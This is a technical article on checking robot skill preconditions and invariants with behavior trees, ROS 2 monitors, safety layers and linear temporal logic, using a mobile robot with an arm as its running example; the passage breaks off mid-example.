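# Behavior trees and runtime verification monitors as carriers of robot skill preconditions

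## What a skill precondition is and where a robot can check it

A robot skill is a named operation that a planner can call, such as navigate, pick or open gripper. The planner supplies the name and a few arguments ("navigate, kitchen"), and other software works out the wheel speeds and joint angles. Most skills have preconditions, which are facts that must hold when the skill starts. For example, a robot cannot pick up a cup while its gripper is full, and it should not drive with its arm stretched out.

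The planner can test these facts, but engineers often want the test in separate software, and three tools can provide it. A behavior tree is a tree of control nodes and skills that selects at short intervals which skill to run, and one of its leaves can hold the test. A runtime verification monitor reads events from the running robot and checks them against a formal rule. A safety executive sits between the planner and the robot and allows, blocks or overrides each command. When a large language model does the planning, an easier option is to write the precondition into the model's instructions as an ordinary sentence.

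### Layers, skills and conditions

Robot software usually comes in layers. A planner at the top chooses the skills and their order. The skills start and supervise the robot's long-running operations, and controllers turn those operations into motor commands many times a second. The layers' names vary between laboratories. *Proskill* (Ingrand, 2024) calls the middle layer "acting" and distinguishes it from planning because it has to respond to events as they occur and has no time for long searches.

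On a real robot, even a simple test crosses several of these layers. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues, 2021) describes a humanoid that must break off its errand when its battery falls below 30%. A leaf of the behavior tree calls a battery-level skill, the skill sends a request to a battery-reading program, and the reading returns by the same route to the program that holds the rule.

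Preconditions have two companions. An invariant is a fact that must hold the whole time a skill, or the whole robot, is running. A postcondition is a fact that should hold once the skill has succeeded. Mayr, Rovida and Krueger (2023), in *SkiROS2*, a control platform built around skills, give a pick skill all three:

- before the start, the gripper is empty and the object is in a container, which the software infers from its stored model of the world (the call needs to name only the object and the arm);
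- during the pick, the robot stays at that container (they call this a "hold-condition");
- afterwards, the gripper is no longer empty and it holds the object.

SkiROS2 tests the hold-condition at every tick, which is the signal that travels down a behavior tree and makes its nodes evaluate. It tests the postconditions after the skill's code has finished, and if they do not hold, the skill counts as failed.

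All these conditions consist of predicates, true-or-false statements about the world that software evaluates from sensor data. "The gripper is empty" is a predicate, and it becomes a precondition only when somebody attaches it to a skill. Many skills can use the same predicate, which is why *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) recommends building conditions from small, reusable predicates.

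The scheme comes from automated planning. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described each operator of their problem solver by a name, a precondition formula and its effects, and distinguished the operator from the routine that moves the robot. STRIPS tested preconditions against its own model of the world during planning, before the robot moved. A check on a running robot instead uses sensor readings from the moment the skill is called.

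A skill's precondition and invariant on the same quantity can differ. Ingrand's takeoff skill for a drone has four preconditions: no other skill controls the drone's motion, the drone is on the ground, its position estimate is valid and its battery is "Good". Once the motors run, the battery invariant is looser and fails only at "Critical", the level below "Low". A drone with a "Low" battery therefore cannot start a takeoff, but it can continue one if the battery drops to "Low" on the way up. This is sensible because interrupting a takeoff has its own risks. If the invariant fails, the software interrupts the takeoff command and the skill returns a status that records the reason.

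### Conditions for success and conditions for safety

Some preconditions prevent a skill from being run when it would fail, while others prevent it from being run when it would work but do damage. *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds on a four-legged robot with a language model as its planner. Navigation requires a known target location because without one the robot has nowhere to go. It also requires a battery reserve, and when the researchers simulated a reserve of 9%, the software blocked the walk from starting. A robot can still walk at 9%, but the check guards against what may happen later in the walk.

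When a condition for success is not met, the skill usually fails, and the planner receives the failure and tries something else. But a skill may well succeed when a condition for safety is not met. For example, a robot that drives with its arm out can reach the kitchen, and the planner then receives "succeeded" even if the arm knocked something over on the way. Planners correct themselves mainly through failure feedback, and they get none in this case, so a safety condition needs its own test.

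A single predicate often serves both purposes, as with the folded arm. PAL Robotics' *TIAGo Safety and regulatory reference*, written for the company's wheeled robots with arms, recommends driving with the arms folded and the torso low so that the arms are less likely to hit something and the centre of mass stays low and near the middle, which makes the robot harder to tip over. An older tutorial for a two-armed robot, *Simulation Setup Tutorial 3*, gives the same instruction because a robot with its arms out is likely to hit walls.

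That follows from how navigation software plans. It searches for a path for the robot's footprint, a flat circle or polygon drawn around the robot. The search doesn't account for an arm that sticks out beyond the footprint, so it treats a doorway as passable if the base fits through. The arm then catches on the door frame, which stops the drive and damages the robot. According to *Navigation Concepts*, part of the documentation for Nav2, the main navigation framework for ROS 2, other software can update the footprint while the robot runs, for instance when an attached arm moves. A robot with that feature could drive with its arm out, but it would find fewer routes, and the feature would not improve its balance.

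### The example: an arm, a gripper and a moving base

*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) uses a simulated robot with a wheeled Husky base and a Kinova arm and gripper on top. The robot may start driving only when the arm is in one of two poses, both of which count as "folded" here. In STOWED, the arm is folded close to the body. In CARRY, it is still compact, but it holds the gripper and any object where they do not block the lidar, the laser scanner the robot depends on to detect obstacles. The robot may not open its gripper while it is driving.

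They add a rule against new arm movements during a drive. "Arm folded" as a precondition of navigate covers only the moment of departure, but the engineer wants the arm to stay folded for the whole drive, which is an invariant. The rule mostly enforces that invariant by making "the base is not driving" a precondition of every arm skill. However, an arm that has only just begun to unfold when the drive request arrives may still count as STOWED, and nothing in the rules then stops it from unfolding further.

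Without such rules, the robot can do the wrong thing even when each component handles its own request correctly. In one scenario, the robot picked up a box, moved to CARRY and started a five-metre drive. Two metres in, it received a request to open the gripper, opened it and dropped the box. In another, the arm unfolded while the base was moving. Nav2 has no information about whether the arm is safely folded, and MoveIt 2, the framework that plans arm motion, has none about whether the base is driving.

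### From the call to the motors

ROS 2 is a widely used software platform for robots. A robot that uses it runs many separate programs, called nodes, which exchange data in three ways. ROS 2's *Interfaces (topics, services, actions)* distinguishes them by the kind of communication they support. A topic carries a continuous one-way stream, such as laser scans, from any number of publishers to any number of subscribers. A service is a short exchange of one request and one response. An action is for longer tasks. A client sends a goal, receives feedback during the task and a result at the end, and can cancel in between. The action server, which is the program that receives the goal, can also reject it at the outset.

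Skills such as navigation are a natural fit for ROS 2 actions. The client sends a target position as a goal to the NavigateToPose action. A behavior tree inside Nav2 then calls one server to compute a path and another to follow it. The path follower publishes velocity commands on a topic, usually "cmd_vel", and the base controller turns them into wheel motion. For arm movements, MoveIt 2 separately plans a trajectory and sends it as an action goal to the arm's controller, and no step in either process checks the other.

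### What a language-model planner puts out

A language model produces text, which other software must turn into something like an action goal before the robot moves. The text can take several forms. In *ROSClaw*, which links language models to ROS 2 (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026), the model writes tool calls, and one of its eight tools sends action goals, for example to Nav2. BT-Agent's model likewise picks one skill with its arguments and waits for the outcome before it picks the next. Hübel and colleagues compared BT-Agent with a planner that writes whole Python programs.

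A model can also write an entire behavior tree. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026), the model first fetches the available skills, their parameters and the permitted control nodes from the robot. The robot's software validates the finished tree before running it, which catches invented skills and arguments of the wrong type. This validation does not check the state of the world, so a tree that moves the robot with its arm extended can pass.

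A prompt-level rule is a safety rule that the model receives as text and must itself interpret and follow. ROSClaw's instructions contain four short ones: check sensors, obey limits, explain reasoning, replan if blocked. The instructions also state the limits, which for a small wheeled robot are 1.0 metre per second and 1.5 radians per second. A piece of code also examines every tool call and blocks any direct velocity command above the same limits. For the robot with the arm, a prompt-level rule might be: "Fold the arm before you call navigate, and never open the gripper while driving."

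### One navigate call, four places to check

Suppose a person tells this robot to take a box to the kitchen while its arm is still stretched out over a table. The robot should fold its arm next, but a planner that overlooks this calls navigate instead.

The prompt is the earliest place to catch the mistake. It contains the rule and whatever the surrounding software has reported about the arm, so the model should choose to fold the arm first. This check is part of how the model decides what to write, so it produces no separate pass or fail result for other programs to read. Cardenas and colleagues put the model's thinking time at one to three seconds, so the prompt's information about the arm is at least that old when the model issues its call.

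If the call to navigate passes through a behavior tree, a condition node can run first. This leaf node tests whether the arm is folded and returns success or failure without moving anything. If it returns failure, the drive never starts. BT-Agent tests preconditions before a physical skill begins and runs further checks at every tick, which the model cannot switch off through the arguments it supplies. A robot with Nav2 has two trees that could hold the condition, the application's own and the one inside Nav2. A condition in the application's tree protects only the calls that go through that tree, while one in Nav2's tree would cover a goal from any program, as long as the goal runs that tree.

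Next the goal crosses the ROS interface between client and server, and Paltrinieri and Ferrando put their monitor there. The monitor compares the arm's joint positions with the two permitted poses. If neither matches, it sends the client a rejection and Nav2 never receives the goal. Because traffic for both the base and the arm passes through the monitor, it can apply a rule that involves both.

The last place to check a precondition is a layer below the planner, which can stop a command no matter which program issued it. Safety executives work at this layer, as do simpler devices close to the wheels. The node described in Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* reads sensor data directly, bypassing the maps and path planners, and stops or slows the base. With the sample settings in Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor*, it stops the robot when at least four laser points fall inside a zone that reaches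 40 centimetres ahead, and a somewhat larger zone is used to slow the robot down. The node doesn't check the arm's joints, but an engineer could block velocity commands at the same point while the arm is extended. The node runs on an ordinary processor and, according to its documentation, has no hard real-time safety certification.

At a still lower level, wiring can enforce the rule. MiR's *Locomotion interface*, for a mobile base that carries other equipment on top, has two output pins that deliver 0 volts while the base drives and 24 volts while it stands still. The manufacturer intends them to put the equipment into a safe state during a drive, for example by engaging its brakes. If the equipment is an arm, this would block arm and gripper commands from any planner. Whether a gripper without power keeps hold of the box depends on the gripper. Keeping the base still while the arm is out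 would require a signal from the arm to the base.

A skill call can go through more than one of these checks. In the skill model of *Cross-layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems* (2024), the executive layer manages the skills and the functional layer beneath it carries them out. The executive layer tests each request first, then the functional layer tests it again, and the skill runs only if both tests pass.

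## How behavior trees check preconditions

A behavior tree checks a skill's precondition with a condition node placed before the skill in the same branch. The type of node that joins the two determines whether the tree repeats the check while the skill runs, and so whether the condition also works as an invariant.

### Ticks, return values and node types

The program that runs the tree sends a signal called a tick to its root at a fixed rate, for instance ten times a second. The nodes pass the tick down from left to right, and each node that receives it returns one of three values to its parent. "Success" means a skill has finished or a condition holds. "Failure" means the skill could not finish or the condition does not hold. "Running" means a skill needs more time. During a long drive, the tree receives "running" at every tick and can switch to another skill before the drive ends.

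*Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* (Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) sets out these rules as Java code because the same tree can behave differently in different libraries. It includes a second signal, halt, which stops a running node. The skill's node has to pass the halt on to the software that moves the robot, for example by cancelling a ROS 2 action.

Skills and conditions are the leaves of the tree. Four types of node connect them:

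- A sequence ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that returns failure or running. It succeeds only if all of them succeed.
- A fallback, which some libraries call a selector, stops at the first child that returns success or running. It fails only if all of them fail.
- A parallel node ticks all its children, even if some are still running, and succeeds when a chosen number of them have succeeded.
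- A decorator has one child and changes its result or repeats it. An inverter swaps success and failure, and a retry node runs a failed skill again.

A condition node should only read data. Ghiorzi and colleagues assume that it changes nothing in the robot's surroundings, but no tree can guarantee this about the code inside the node. At ten ticks a second, a tree can evaluate the same condition 1,800 times during a three-minute drive, so a test that nudged the arm to check whether it was locked could nudge it 1,800 times. A halt could not stop the movement, because it has no effect on condition nodes. The test must also be quick, because the tree does nothing else until the node returns.

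How often a precondition is evaluated can also change between software versions. BehaviorTree.CPP, a widely used C++ library, can test preconditions with short scripts. According to ROS's *Changelog for package behaviortree_cpp* (2025), version 4.3.6 reduced how often the library runs those scripts. This doesn't affect a script that only reads values, but it would change the behavior of one that also moves something or keeps a count.

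### A drive to the kitchen, tick by tick

The robot from the previous section needs a folded arm before it drives. A common way to write this is:

```
Sequence
    Fallback
        Arm stowed?           (condition)
        Stow arm              (skill)
    Navigate to the kitchen   (skill)
```

The fallback makes sure that the arm is stowed: if it already is, the condition succeeds and the robot skips the stowing. Suppose that the arm starts out extended and needs three seconds to fold. Five seconds into the drive it unfolds again, perhaps because another program has sent it a command. The tree behaves as follows with each of the two common types of sequence:

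| Time | Arm | Reactive sequence | Sequence with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | extended | condition fails, "stow arm" starts | the same |
| 0.1 s | folding | condition fails, "stow arm" continues | the same |
| 3.0 s | stowed | condition succeeds, "navigate" starts | the same |
| 3.1 s | stowed | condition succeeds, "navigate" continues | "navigate" continues, no test |
| 8.0 s | unfolding | condition fails, "stow arm" starts, "navigate" stops | "navigate" continues, no test |

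A reactive sequence starts from its first child at every tick. At 8.0 seconds the fallback returns "running" because the arm is folding again, so the sequence halts any later child that is still active, here the drive. Once the arm is stowed, the tree starts the drive again.

A sequence with memory stores the position of the child that returned "running" and sends the next tick directly to it, so it does not recheck the condition during the drive. The robot keeps driving with its arm out, and if it reaches the kitchen, the tree returns success.

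The reactive version can stop the arm too early. The condition has to allow for a small error in the arm's position, so it succeeds slightly before the arm has finished folding. If the fallback is reactive too, it halts "stow arm" at that moment, leaving the arm only just inside the permitted range, where a bump in the floor could push it out again. A fallback with memory avoids this because it lets "stow arm" finish. The outer sequence should still be reactive.

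The other problem is that at 8.0 seconds the tree starts "stow arm" before it halts "navigate", so both are briefly active. Ghiorzi and colleagues list this overlap as an open issue for reactive nodes in general. Here it breaks the rule that the arm must not start moving while the base is driving. Ghiorzi and colleagues also assume that a halt takes less than one tick period, but a heavy robot can't stop in a tenth of a second. Either the halt returns before the base has stopped, or the entire tree waits for the base to stop.

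### How far the robot drives before it stops

The stopping distance depends on the tick rate, the speed and the brakes. The numbers here are illustrative. Let the robot drive at v = 0.8 metres per second, with T = 0.1 seconds between ticks. The cancellation takes c = 0.1 seconds to reach the wheels, and the robot brakes at a = 1 metre per second squared. In the worst case the arm leaves the permitted range just after a tick, and the robot then travels

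d = v(T + c) + v²/(2a) = 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48 metres

in one second. An arm whose hand moves outwards at 0.25 metres per second would stick out another 25 centimetres by then.

| Tick rate | Speed | Distance until standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 0.8 m/s | 1.20 m |
| 10 per second | 0.8 m/s | 0.48 m |
| 100 per second | 0.8 m/s | 0.41 m |
| 10 per second | 0.4 m/s | 0.16 m |

Ticking ten times faster than in the base case shortens the distance by only 7 centimetres, while halving the robot's speed shortens it by 32. The age of the sensor reading must be added to T. The formula does not apply to a sequence with memory. If the arm unfolds two metres into a five-metre drive, it stays unfolded for the remaining three.

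### When a sequence should have memory

Some conditions need to hold only at the start of a sequence. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves objects between two stations and recharges when its battery is below 30%. The recharging branch is a sequence that begins with the condition "battery lower than 30%?" and ends with charging until the battery is full. If this sequence were reactive, the robot would leave the charger as soon as it reached 30% and soon have to come back.

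Ingrand's drone may continue a takeoff with less battery than it needs to start one. A reactive sequence with the single condition "battery good?" would interrupt the climb. The engineer needs a strict condition that the tree tests once and a looser one that it tests at every tick.

It is easy to choose the wrong type because the names differ between sources. Ghiorzi and colleagues compared their own terms with those of BehaviorTree.CPP and of a 2018 textbook by Colledanchise and Ögren:

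| At the next tick, the node ... | 2018 textbook | BehaviorTree.CPP | Ghiorzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| starts from the first child | Sequence | ReactiveSequence | ReactiveSequence |
| returns to the running child | Sequence with memory | Sequence | SequenceWithMemory |
| returns to the running child, or to the failed one after a failure | – | SequenceWithMemory | – |

An engineer who copies a "Sequence" from the textbook into BehaviorTree.CPP therefore loses the repeated check. In the library's plain Sequence, once a child returns "running", "previous children will NOT be ticked again" (Faconti, 2025, *sequence_node.h File Reference*). The library's SequenceWithMemory also resumes at the same child after a failure, according to Polaris Notebook's *Learning BehaviourTree.CPP*, the source for part of the table's last row. If "navigate" fails and the robot tries again, a plain Sequence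 retests the arm, but SequenceWithMemory does not.

One of the library's examples, ROS's *t04_reactive_sequence.cpp*, shows a battery check before a drive in both forms. The reactive form groups the spoken message "mission started" and the drive in an inner plain Sequence. Without that inner node, the robot would repeat the message at every tick.

Using a parallel node to keep testing a condition during a skill has two drawbacks. First, the node ticks all its children before checking the results, so "navigate" starts even if "arm stowed?" has just failed, and the node halts it a moment later. Second, BehaviorTree.CPP's Parallel corresponds to what Ghiorzi and colleagues call a parallel with memory, which does not tick a child again after it returns success or failure. A condition returns one of these at the first tick, so the node tests it only once.

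### Building the tree from a table of skills

An engineer can place each condition in the tree by hand, or a program can derive the tree from a list of the robot's skills. *Towards Blended Reactive Planning and Acting using Behavior Trees* (Colledanchise, Almeida and Ögren, 2016) describes a program that does this by backward chaining, which starts from the goal and works back to what the robot has to do first. The program needs a table of each skill's preconditions and postconditions.

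The program makes a small tree for every postcondition. The top node is a fallback, and its first child is the postcondition. The other children are sequences, one for each skill that can achieve the postcondition. Each sequence lists the skill's preconditions first and the skill last. A skill therefore runs only if the postcondition does not hold yet and all the skill's preconditions do.

The complete tree grows out of these small ones:

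1. The program starts with a sequence that contains only the goal conditions.
2. The robot runs this tree until it returns failure.
3. The program looks for a failed condition that it has not expanded before and replaces it with the small tree for that condition.
4. If the new part conflicts with what the robot does before it, the program moves it further to the left so that it runs earlier.
5. The robot runs the larger tree, and the process repeats.

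Suppose the kitchen robot's table has two entries. "Navigate" requires a stowed arm and puts the robot in the kitchen. "Stow arm" requires a base that is standing still and results in a stowed arm. With the goal "robot in kitchen", two expansions give this tree:

```
Fallback
    Robot in kitchen?
    Sequence
        Fallback
            Arm stowed?
            Sequence
                Base still?
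                Stow arm
        Navigate to the kitchen
```

The only addition to the earlier pattern is the precondition "base still?" on "stow arm", which prevents the robot from stowing its arm while the base is moving. If the arm unfolds during the drive, "base still?" fails, so the outer sequence also fails and halts "navigate". The tree returns failure until the base has stopped and "stow arm" can start, so the program that runs the tree must keep sending ticks and not abandon the task.

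In an example from Colledanchise and colleagues, a robot has to place a cube in a marked area using the skills move, pick and place. Four expansions produce a tree that can do this. If the cube slips out of the gripper, the condition "cube in hand" fails at the next tick and the robot picks the cube up again without replanning. If somebody hands the robot the cube, it skips the picking.

Step 4 is necessary, for example, when an obstacle blocks the path while the robot is carrying the cube. The program adds a part to the tree that removes the obstacle. This requires an empty hand, but the robot reaches the new part only when it is holding the cube. The program moves the part to the left, and the robot then puts the cube down, clears the path and fetches the cube again. The method assumes that an order without conflicts exists. The researchers tested it in a physics simulator, on a mobile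 robot whose path other agents kept blocking and clearing, and on a two-armed robot that assembled a phone.

Several skills can achieve the same postcondition. *Improving the Performance of Backward Chained Behavior Trees that use Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a character that needs food. The character can pick an apple if it is close to one. If that fails, it can kill a cow, which requires being close to the cow and having a sword. Each skill has its own preconditions, so the character does not need a sword to pick an apple.

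Backward chaining helps with safety because an engineer enters "arm stowed" once, in the entry for "navigate", and the program adds it wherever it uses that skill. But if the entry lacks the condition, every tree that uses the skill lacks it too, and tests may not reveal that a safety condition is missing.

Giunchiglia, Colledanchise and colleagues also attach pre- and postconditions directly to actions, in what they call conditional behavior trees. They use a separate tool to check for violated preconditions before the robot runs.

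### Conditions as attributes in BehaviorTree.CPP

In BehaviorTree.CPP, an author can use an ordinary condition node or write the condition as an attribute of the skill's node. The attribute contains a short script that reads values from the blackboard, a shared store through which the nodes of a tree exchange data. The library's header file, in the copy published by ROS, lists four such preconditions, which the library tests in this order:

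| Attribute | When the library tests it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `_failureIf` | before the start | if true, the node returns failure |
| `_successIf` | before the start | if true, the node returns success without running |
| `_skipIf` | before the start | if true, the node returns "skipped" |
| `_while` | before the start and at every tick while the node runs | if false, the node stops and returns "skipped" |

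ROS's copy of *tree_node.cpp*, part of the library's source code, shows when preconditions are checked. Only `_while` can serve as an invariant, because the other three have no effect once the skill has started, even under a reactive sequence. In *Precondition not checked in ReactiveSequence*, mrjogo (2025) reported this as a bug, having expected `_successIf` to end a running node when a variable changed. The variable changed at the third tick, but the node kept running. Version 4.9.0 added code comments explaining the rule, according to BehaviorTree.CPP's *Releases*.

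`_while` has a different problem. When its condition is false, the node returns "skipped", a fourth return value that a plain Sequence does not treat as a failure. In ROS's copy of *sequence_node.cpp*, the sequence continues with the next child. Suppose a sequence contains "navigate", with the attribute `_while="arm_stowed"`, and then "open gripper". If the arm unfolds in the corridor, the robot stops driving, as intended, but then opens its gripper and drops the box there. The sequence still returns success because not all of its children were skipped.

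Of the two, only `_failureIf` reports a failure, but unlike `_while`, it does not keep checking the condition during the drive. Putting an ordinary condition node and the skill under a reactive sequence provides both behaviors.

The library also has attributes called postconditions: `_onSuccess`, `_onFailure`, `_onHalted` and `_post`. They run a script when the node ends, for example to store a value. Unlike the postconditions in SkiROS2, they do not test whether the skill achieved its effect. An author who wants that test has to add a condition node after the skill.

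### py_trees, Nav2 and Flowstate

py_trees is the main behavior tree library for Python. ROS's *py_trees* lists sequences with and without memory, and the author chooses between them with a setting in the code. This is clearer than two similar names, because a reader can see "memory=False" next to the node. The library also has a decorator called EternalGuard, which keeps testing a condition for as long as the part of the tree beneath it is running.

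py_trees' *Terminology* recommends collecting incoming data at the front of the tree, or outside it, and storing it on the blackboard. All later nodes then work with the same data during a tick. Otherwise one condition could see the arm as stowed and another, a few milliseconds later, as extended.

Nav2 uses BehaviorTree.CPP for the tree inside its navigation server. Nav2 supplies navigation skills and conditions such as IsStuck, as delib-flow's *Custom Behavior Trees* describes, and other applications can load these nodes into their own trees. The conditions concern navigation, so an engineer who wants to check that the arm is stowed has to add that condition. Its position in the tree also matters. Nav2's tree for replanning and recovery has one part that drives to the goal and another that tries to resolve problems. A condition in the first part would not cover recoveries that move the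 base, such as turning on the spot.

Some users find even the structure of this tree hard to follow. In the ROS Answers post *Navigate with replanning and recovery BT Nav2 work*, one asks why the recovery part contains a sequence that resumes at the failed child when, as far as they can tell, a failure there ends the whole navigation anyway.

Flowstate is Intrinsic's commercial development platform for industrial robots. According to Intrinsic's *Behavior trees*, any node can have a condition as a decorator, which the software evaluates when the node is due to run. If the condition is false, the node fails; otherwise it runs until it succeeds or fails. The software does not test the condition again during the run, so the condition is a precondition in the strict sense.

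A Flowstate condition can be an expression over blackboard data, such as a check that a pose estimate has a score above 0.75, or a whole subtree. The subtree may call skills. In one example, the condition is true if a skill finds a connector with the camera. This goes against the rule that conditions should only read, because Flowstate skills also control the equipment. The risk is smaller than in a reactive tree because Flowstate does not repeat the condition at every tick, but a condition should still not call skills that move the robot.

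### How developers use behavior trees

*Behavior Trees in Action* (2020), an earlier study by Ghzouli and colleagues, searched GitHub for robot projects that use behavior tree libraries, excluded tutorials and courses, and measured the size and structure of the remaining trees. Their *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) compared behavior trees with state machines, the older standard for robot behavior. It found that the use of behavior trees in open-source projects was increasing rapidly, and that developers structured models and reused code in similar ways with both.

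For the 2026 study of developers' experiences, one researcher spent three months introducing behavior trees to a team at an automotive company, and the group then surveyed 34 practitioners in industry and universities. Most of those surveyed used BehaviorTree.CPP or py_trees, and most did not use a planning algorithm to generate or change their trees. Most of these developers therefore place conditions by hand rather than generating them through backward chaining.

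Without a planner, practitioners found it hard to choose the best order of nodes. Order also matters for safety, because a condition to the right of its skill cannot prevent the skill from starting. There was no agreement on how much detail a tree should show. If a single node stands for "fetch the box", any check on the arm is inside that node's code, where a reader of the tree can't see it.

Practitioners reported that behavior trees made the robot's decisions easier to understand and discuss, including with people who are not engineers. A reviewer who does not program can notice that the "arm stowed?" check is missing before a drive action.

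### Where the protection has gaps

A condition protects only the branch that contains it. Suppose the pick-and-place robot from Ghzouli and colleagues' example has an "arm stowed?" condition in its pick-and-place branch but not in its recharging branch. If the battery falls below 30% during a pick, the tree switches to the recharging branch and the robot drives off with its arm extended. In that example, all drives use the same "move" subtree, with the destination as a parameter. Putting the condition inside this subtree, under a reactive sequence, covers every drive the tree can start. A program that sends a goal straight to Nav2 still bypasses the condition.

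The same example shows that knowing a step was completed cannot replace checking a condition. After recharging, the robot resumes its work and skips the steps it has already completed. If the battery ran low during the pick, the robot skips the drive to the pick station, even though it is now at the charger. The pick therefore needs its own condition to check that the robot is near the object.

Authors can also leave out a condition, and the tree will still run. delib-flow's introductory example, from a package of demonstrations for the TIAGo robot, is a sequence of two "navigate" nodes, first to the kitchen and then to the office. TIAGo's manufacturer recommends driving the robot with its arm folded, but the tree has no condition on the arm. The omission is reasonable in a first example, but people copy these examples. The same gap is harder to see in Flowstate, where an "all of" condition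 is true if its list of conditions is empty. If a program fills in the list and finds nothing to put there, the resulting check always passes.

Some preconditions are in the code but not in the tree. Köckemann, Calisi and colleagues, in *Planning for Automated Testing of Implicit Constraints in Behavior Trees*, describe hidden relations between nodes in practical applications. For example, one node may need data that another has produced, or the hardware may require a certain order. An engineer who moves a node can break such a relation without noticing.

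Old data on the blackboard is another weakness. Suppose a program writes "arm_stowed = true" and then crashes. The value stays on the blackboard, and the condition succeeds at every tick, whatever the arm does. Since version 4.6, BehaviorTree.CPP has stored a time and a sequence number with each entry, and the release notes for that version describe new nodes that use them, for example to skip part of the tree unless an entry has changed. An ordinary condition does not check the entry's age, so the tree's author has to add that check. py_trees_ros_tutorials shows a safer arrangement, in which the node that puts battery data on the blackboard returns success only while data is coming in, and otherwise holds up the rest of the tree. Fresh data can still be incorrect, but that is a separate problem with the sensors and the predicate.

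The meaning of a tree can change with a software update as well. BehaviorTree.CPP's release notes call its reactive nodes "hard to use correctly", because there is no easy answer to what should happen when one of them has several long-running children. The stow-then-drive pattern has exactly two. Faconti (2025) documents a setting named "throw_if_multiple_running" for the reactive sequence, which is off by default. The changelog records several changes that affect conditions:

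- Version 4.3.4 (July 2023) stopped running preconditions on a node that is already running.
- Version 4.3.8 (October 2023) made the reactive nodes behave more like those in version 3.8, and version 4.6.0 (April 2024) changed their checks again.
- Version 4.7.0 (April 2025) changed the separate Precondition decorator, which now tests its condition once and then lets its child run to the end. A tree that relied on repeated tests lost them with this update.

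Version 4.9.0 fixed two errors that could stop a correctly written condition from working. A decorator that checks for updated blackboard entries did not pass a halt on to its child, so the skill below it kept running. The script language also calculated A − B + C as A − (B + C). With a charge of 50, a reserve of 30 and a margin of 10, the condition "charge − reserve + margin < 20" is false because the left side equals 30, but older versions calculated 10 and treated the condition as true. An engineer who updates the library should therefore rerun a test in which the arm unfolds during a drive, and check that the robot stops.

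## Turning a written rule into a proof or a monitor

A test in which the arm unfolds during a drive covers a single case. To check whether the tree stops the robot in every case, or to detect violations while the robot works, an engineer needs a rule that software can evaluate. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about sequences of states.

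### A rule in LTL

In LTL, a run of the robot is a sequence of states, and in each state every predicate is either true or false. "And", "or", "not" and "implies" combine predicates within one state. Four operators refer to later states:

| Operator | Symbol | True in the current state if ... |
|---|---|---|
| next p | ○p | p holds in the next state |
| always p | □p | p holds now and in every later state |
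| eventually p | ◇p | p holds now or in some later state |
| p until q | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that |

The precondition of "navigate" becomes "always, a navigation request implies the arm is stowed", or in symbols:

□(navigation_requested → arm_stowed)

An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. In this short run, the base drives from state 1 to state 3:

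| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation requested | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Arm stowed | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Implication | true | true | true | true | false |

In state 0 the arm is extended, but there is no request, so the implication is true. In state 3 the arm unfolds during the drive, and the implication is still true because it applies only at the moment of a request. The new request in state 4 breaks the rule. To keep the arm folded for the whole drive, the engineer needs the invariant "always, driving implies the arm is stowed", which this run breaks in state 3.

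The invariant becomes stricter if it is written with the "until" operator, as "always, a navigation request implies that the arm is stowed until the drive has finished", because "until" also requires the drive to finish at some point. A robot that waits forever behind a closed door would break this rule even if its arm stayed stowed.

### Every run of a model or one run of the robot

Model checking checks a rule before the robot is deployed. The model checker takes a model of the tree and its surroundings and examines every state the model can reach. It either confirms the rule or returns a counterexample, a run of the model that breaks the rule. The check covers runs that nobody thought to test, but its result holds for the real robot only as far as the model matches the real tree and surroundings.

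Runtime verification checks only the run in progress. A monitor can therefore notice a faulty driver or a person interfering, even if no model includes them, but only after they have had an effect. In *Monitoring ROS2*, Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) consider runtime verification suitable for systems too complex to verify formally. They include ROS 2 applications, partly because the applications' programs can join and leave at any time.

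A monitor has seen only the beginning of a run, so it needs three verdicts: true, false and undecided. Which of them it can ever reach depends on the rule:

| Rule | Can become true? | Can become false? |
|---|---|---|
| Always, a navigation request implies the arm is stowed | no | yes, at the first violation |
| Eventually, the arm is stowed | yes, once it is stowed | no |
| Always, a low battery implies that the robot eventually heads for the charger | no | no |
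| Always, a low battery implies that the robot heads for the charger within 10 ticks | no | yes, when 10 ticks have passed |

The rule about the arm stays undecided as long as the robot obeys it, because the next request could still lead to a violation. No finite run can refute a rule that the robot must eventually go to the charger when its battery is low, because the robot could still set off in the next state. If the rule includes a deadline, the monitor can report a violation when the deadline passes. The engineer has to choose a deadline long enough to avoid false alarms but short enough that violations are reported promptly.

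In *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues (2024) determine the three verdicts with an automaton, a set of states connected by conditional transitions. An existing tool translates the LTL rule into the automaton. At each step, the monitor computes which states are still possible. If none are left, the rule is false. If one of them is an accepting state in which the automaton can remain whatever happens next, the rule is true. Otherwise, the verdict is "unknown".

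### Proving that skills find their preconditions met

A behavior tree allows many sequences of skills, depending on which skills succeed or fail. A proof before the run can show that in every sequence, each skill's preconditions hold when it starts.

In *Conditional Behavior Trees*, Giunchiglia, Colledanchise and colleagues describe trees whose skills list their conditions. They call such a tree executable if every sequence of skills it allows meets each skill's preconditions. In their example, a robot goes to the kitchen, finds a bottle and fetches it. If any step fails, a fallback node makes the robot ask a human for help, which has the precondition that a human is nearby. The robot starts next to a human in the living room. If it reaches the kitchen but fails to find the bottle because a chair partly hides it, the tree calls "ask for help" with nobody in the room. The tree is therefore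 not executable.

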